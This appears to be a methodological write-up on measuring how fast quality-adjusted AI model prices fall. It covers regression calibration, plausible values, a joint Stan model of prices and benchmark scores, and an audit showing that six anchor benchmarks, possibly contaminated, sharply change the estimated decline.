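The intervals are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.78 wide, in the order of the table. These widths do not measure the same thing, because only the treatment with the widest interval carries uncertainty about capability into it. Calibration happens once, before the bootstrap, so its interval reflects only the sampling of prices and omits uncertainty about μ, σ_θ² and each model's true capability. The uncertainty in λ is often small, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, but the choice of μ matters more in this case. Replacing the monthly averages with a straight-line trend gives a decline of 0.79, and using one average for all models gives 0.63.

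Under every treatment, most of the interval's width comes from prices. In the first version of the index, differences between the draws made up a median of only 4.9% of the variance of a monthly change. February and September 2025 account for half of the index's decline under plausible values, and OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the September fall. Starting the series one month later, which leaves out the February fall, lowers the rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43.

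The three treatments use the same prices and benchmark scores, so they share most of their sampling error, and the differences between the centres of their intervals come mainly from the treatments themselves. The overlap between the intervals is therefore not evidence that the treatments agree.

### Why the draws flatten the gradient

Zhu draws the plausible values from the benchmark scores alone. Two models with the same few scores therefore have plausible values drawn from the same distribution, even if one costs ten times as much. But if price rises with capability, the more expensive model is probably better. Across the 18 windows, the gradient with plausible values is typically 0.61 times the gradient with point estimates.

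As with draws of training compute under a flat prior, each draw adds a second error, so if all the errors had the same variance, the ratio of the two gradients would be

(σ_θ² + s²) / (σ_θ² + 2s²) = 1/(2 − λ).

A ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a λ of 0.36. Taken literally, this means the gradient of 1.00 is itself badly attenuated and the true gradient is about 2.8.

Rubin's rules don't account for this bias, because the term *B* measures how much the 20 estimates vary, and all 20 are too low for the same reason. The interval of 0.11 to 0.89 is the widest of the three, but its centre still understates the rate of decline.

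The problem is well known in medicine. *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) describes how the developers of QRISK, a calculator of heart-disease risk, filled in missing cholesterol values without using data on who developed heart disease. Their published model showed no relation between cholesterol and risk. About 70% of the values for one type of cholesterol were missing, and a second mistake, in computing a ratio, added to the error. The expected relation appeared when the developers improved the procedure.

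Plausible values work well when ability is the outcome, which is the use survey organisations had in mind. *Predictive Inference Using Latent Variables with Covariates* (Schofield, Junker and colleagues, 2014) shows that the standard versions give biased results when ability is the predictor. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* shows how large the bias can be with a survey example that relates people's political knowledge, measured with four questions, to their sense that voting is a duty. The slope is 0.42 with point estimates, 0.20 with draws that ignore the outcome and 0.67 with a joint model.

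Other evidence favours plausible values. In simulations in *To Score or Not to Score?* (Bhaktha and Lechner, 2021), plausible values and joint models performed well in every scenario, while estimates of a skill's effect based on ordinary test scores were off by up to 55%. The two sets of findings are compatible, because plausible values can avoid attenuation if they are drawn using information about the outcome. For this reason, *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) includes the outcome in the model that generates its draws.

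### Why calibration may not give the right answer either

Correcting for attenuation should make the point-estimate gradient steeper, but regression calibration lowered it from 1.00 to 0.82. Plausible values use the same standard errors as calibration, yet they imply that the point-estimate gradient is far too flat. Equal, classical errors around a correctly specified population cannot explain both results.

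The population model may explain part of the fall in the rate. Calibration shrinks the differences between models that arrived in the same month and keeps the differences between earlier and later arrivals. Older models seldom get cheaper, so a newer and more capable model often costs no more than an older one sold at the same time. Calibration gives more weight to those comparisons, in which price rises little with capability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell even further when Zhu used a single average for all models.

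Calibration also assumes that a capability estimate doesn't help predict price once true capability is known. That is doubtful in this market, because buyers see published benchmark scores and developers may charge more for a model whose scores are high by luck. If prices follow the scores themselves, the regression should keep some of the variation that calibration treats as error.

Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct, and the three rates do not set bounds on the true one. If the errors were classical and the capability scale were sound, the true decline would be faster than 0.89 a year, because the errors would already have biased the point estimates toward zero.

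### Prices and scores in one program

A joint model would estimate capability from scores and prices together. In simplified form, with `entry` for the month in which a model first has a price, its core is:

```stan
theta ~ normal(mu[entry], sigma_theta);                // population
logit_score ~ normal(a[k] .* (theta[m] - d[k]), sigma); // benchmarks
log_price ~ normal(delta[entry] + beta * theta, omega); // first price
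```

A price changes a capability estimate more when the model has fewer scores. Suppose the gradient is 1 and prices scatter around the line with an SD of 1 in logs, so that a price has a precision (inverse variance) of 1. If a model's scores give a standard error of 0.1, their precision is 100 and the price hardly matters. If the standard error is 1, the price counts as much as all the scores together. An expensive model with few scores would get a higher capability estimate than a cheap one with the same scores, and the draws would no longer dilute the gradient.

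The program uses only each model's first price. If it used every monthly price, a listing unchanged for 18 months would count as 18 separate observations of one model. Adding an effect for each model would prevent that, but the month effects would then depend mostly on price changes in continuing models, and the result would be close to a matched-model index. An analyst could instead use this program's draws of `theta` in the 13-month regressions. The gradient should also be free to change over time, since with point estimates it fell from 1.24 in the first window to 0.63 in the last.

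Using prices this way can bias estimates of capability. Some companies sell below cost to win customers, and others charge extra for a well-known name. A joint model would attribute part of the subsidy to low capability and part of the markup to high capability, especially for AI models with few scores.

### Six suspect benchmarks

All three treatments assume that the errors are only scatter and that the underlying scale is sound. Zhu tested that assumption by auditing the ten anchor benchmarks, which connect older models with newer ones. The fit estimates the anchors' difficulties and slopes first, then holds them fixed while it estimates everything else, so a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

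The audit looks for benchmarks on which models from different periods get different scores despite having the same estimated capability. If developers train newer models on a benchmark's questions, for example, those models will score too high on it. The registered test compares models released before and after the benchmark's publication. Seven of the ten anchors are so old that almost no models predate them, so Zhu relied on a second test, which compares models by year of release and allows for scores bunching up near 100%. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond and the AI2 science test ARC.

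Contamination would produce this result, but so would other changes between years, such as a shift in what developers train their models to do.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the estimated price decline was much slower.

| Treatment | Decline, all ten anchors | Decline without the six | 95% interval without the six |
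|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.72 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.001 to 0.71 |
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.17 to 0.79 |

Changing the capability scale can change the rate of price decline without changing the ranking of models. Suppose a company sold a cheap model with capability 0 and an expensive one with capability 1 last year, at log prices of 0 and 1. This year it sells their replacements at the same two prices, with capabilities of 0.5 and 1.5. Log price rises by 1 per unit of capability and the average gain is 0.5, so the quality-adjusted log price has fallen by 0.5. If another scale puts the replacements at 0.1 and 1.1, all four models are still in the same order, but the quality-adjusted log price has fallen by only 0.1. The index depends on the size of the gains over time relative to the gaps between models sold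 at the same time, which a ranking doesn't measure.

In the real index, the average capability gain stayed at about 1.5 standard deviations when the six benchmarks were dropped. The median gradient with point estimates fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

The choice of anchors matters more than the treatment of noise on the new scale, where the three rates differ by only 0.04. With point estimates, dropping the anchors lowers the rate by 0.51 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.74) to 0.38, which is outside the original interval of 0.59 to 1.19. With plausible values, the new rate of 0.34 is inside the original interval, but partly by chance, because attenuation had already lowered the original estimate for reasons unrelated to the suspect benchmarks.

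The range 0.34 to 0.38 should not be treated as the corrected answer. According to the paper's appendix, the registered test could be applied to three anchors (WeirdML, METR's time horizons and a set of mock math competition problems), and all three failed. They are among the four anchors that remain after the six are removed. The remaining anchors also have few scores for early models. WeirdML covers only 10 models from before July 2024, and METR's time horizons cover 11.

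A larger noise term would not repair the scale, because it allows each score to be off independently, whereas contamination raises the scores of many newer models together. A closer description would give each benchmark a shift γ for newer models:

logit(score) = a·(θ − d − γ) + noise, with γ = 0 for older models.

A negative γ means that the benchmark has become easier for newer models of the same capability. But an analyst who allows every anchor to shift can't use the scores to distinguish a general rise in capability from a general fall in difficulty, just as they can't use compute readings to distinguish growth from drift. To separate the two, the analyst has to know that at least one benchmark stayed equally hard, for instance because its questions were kept secret.
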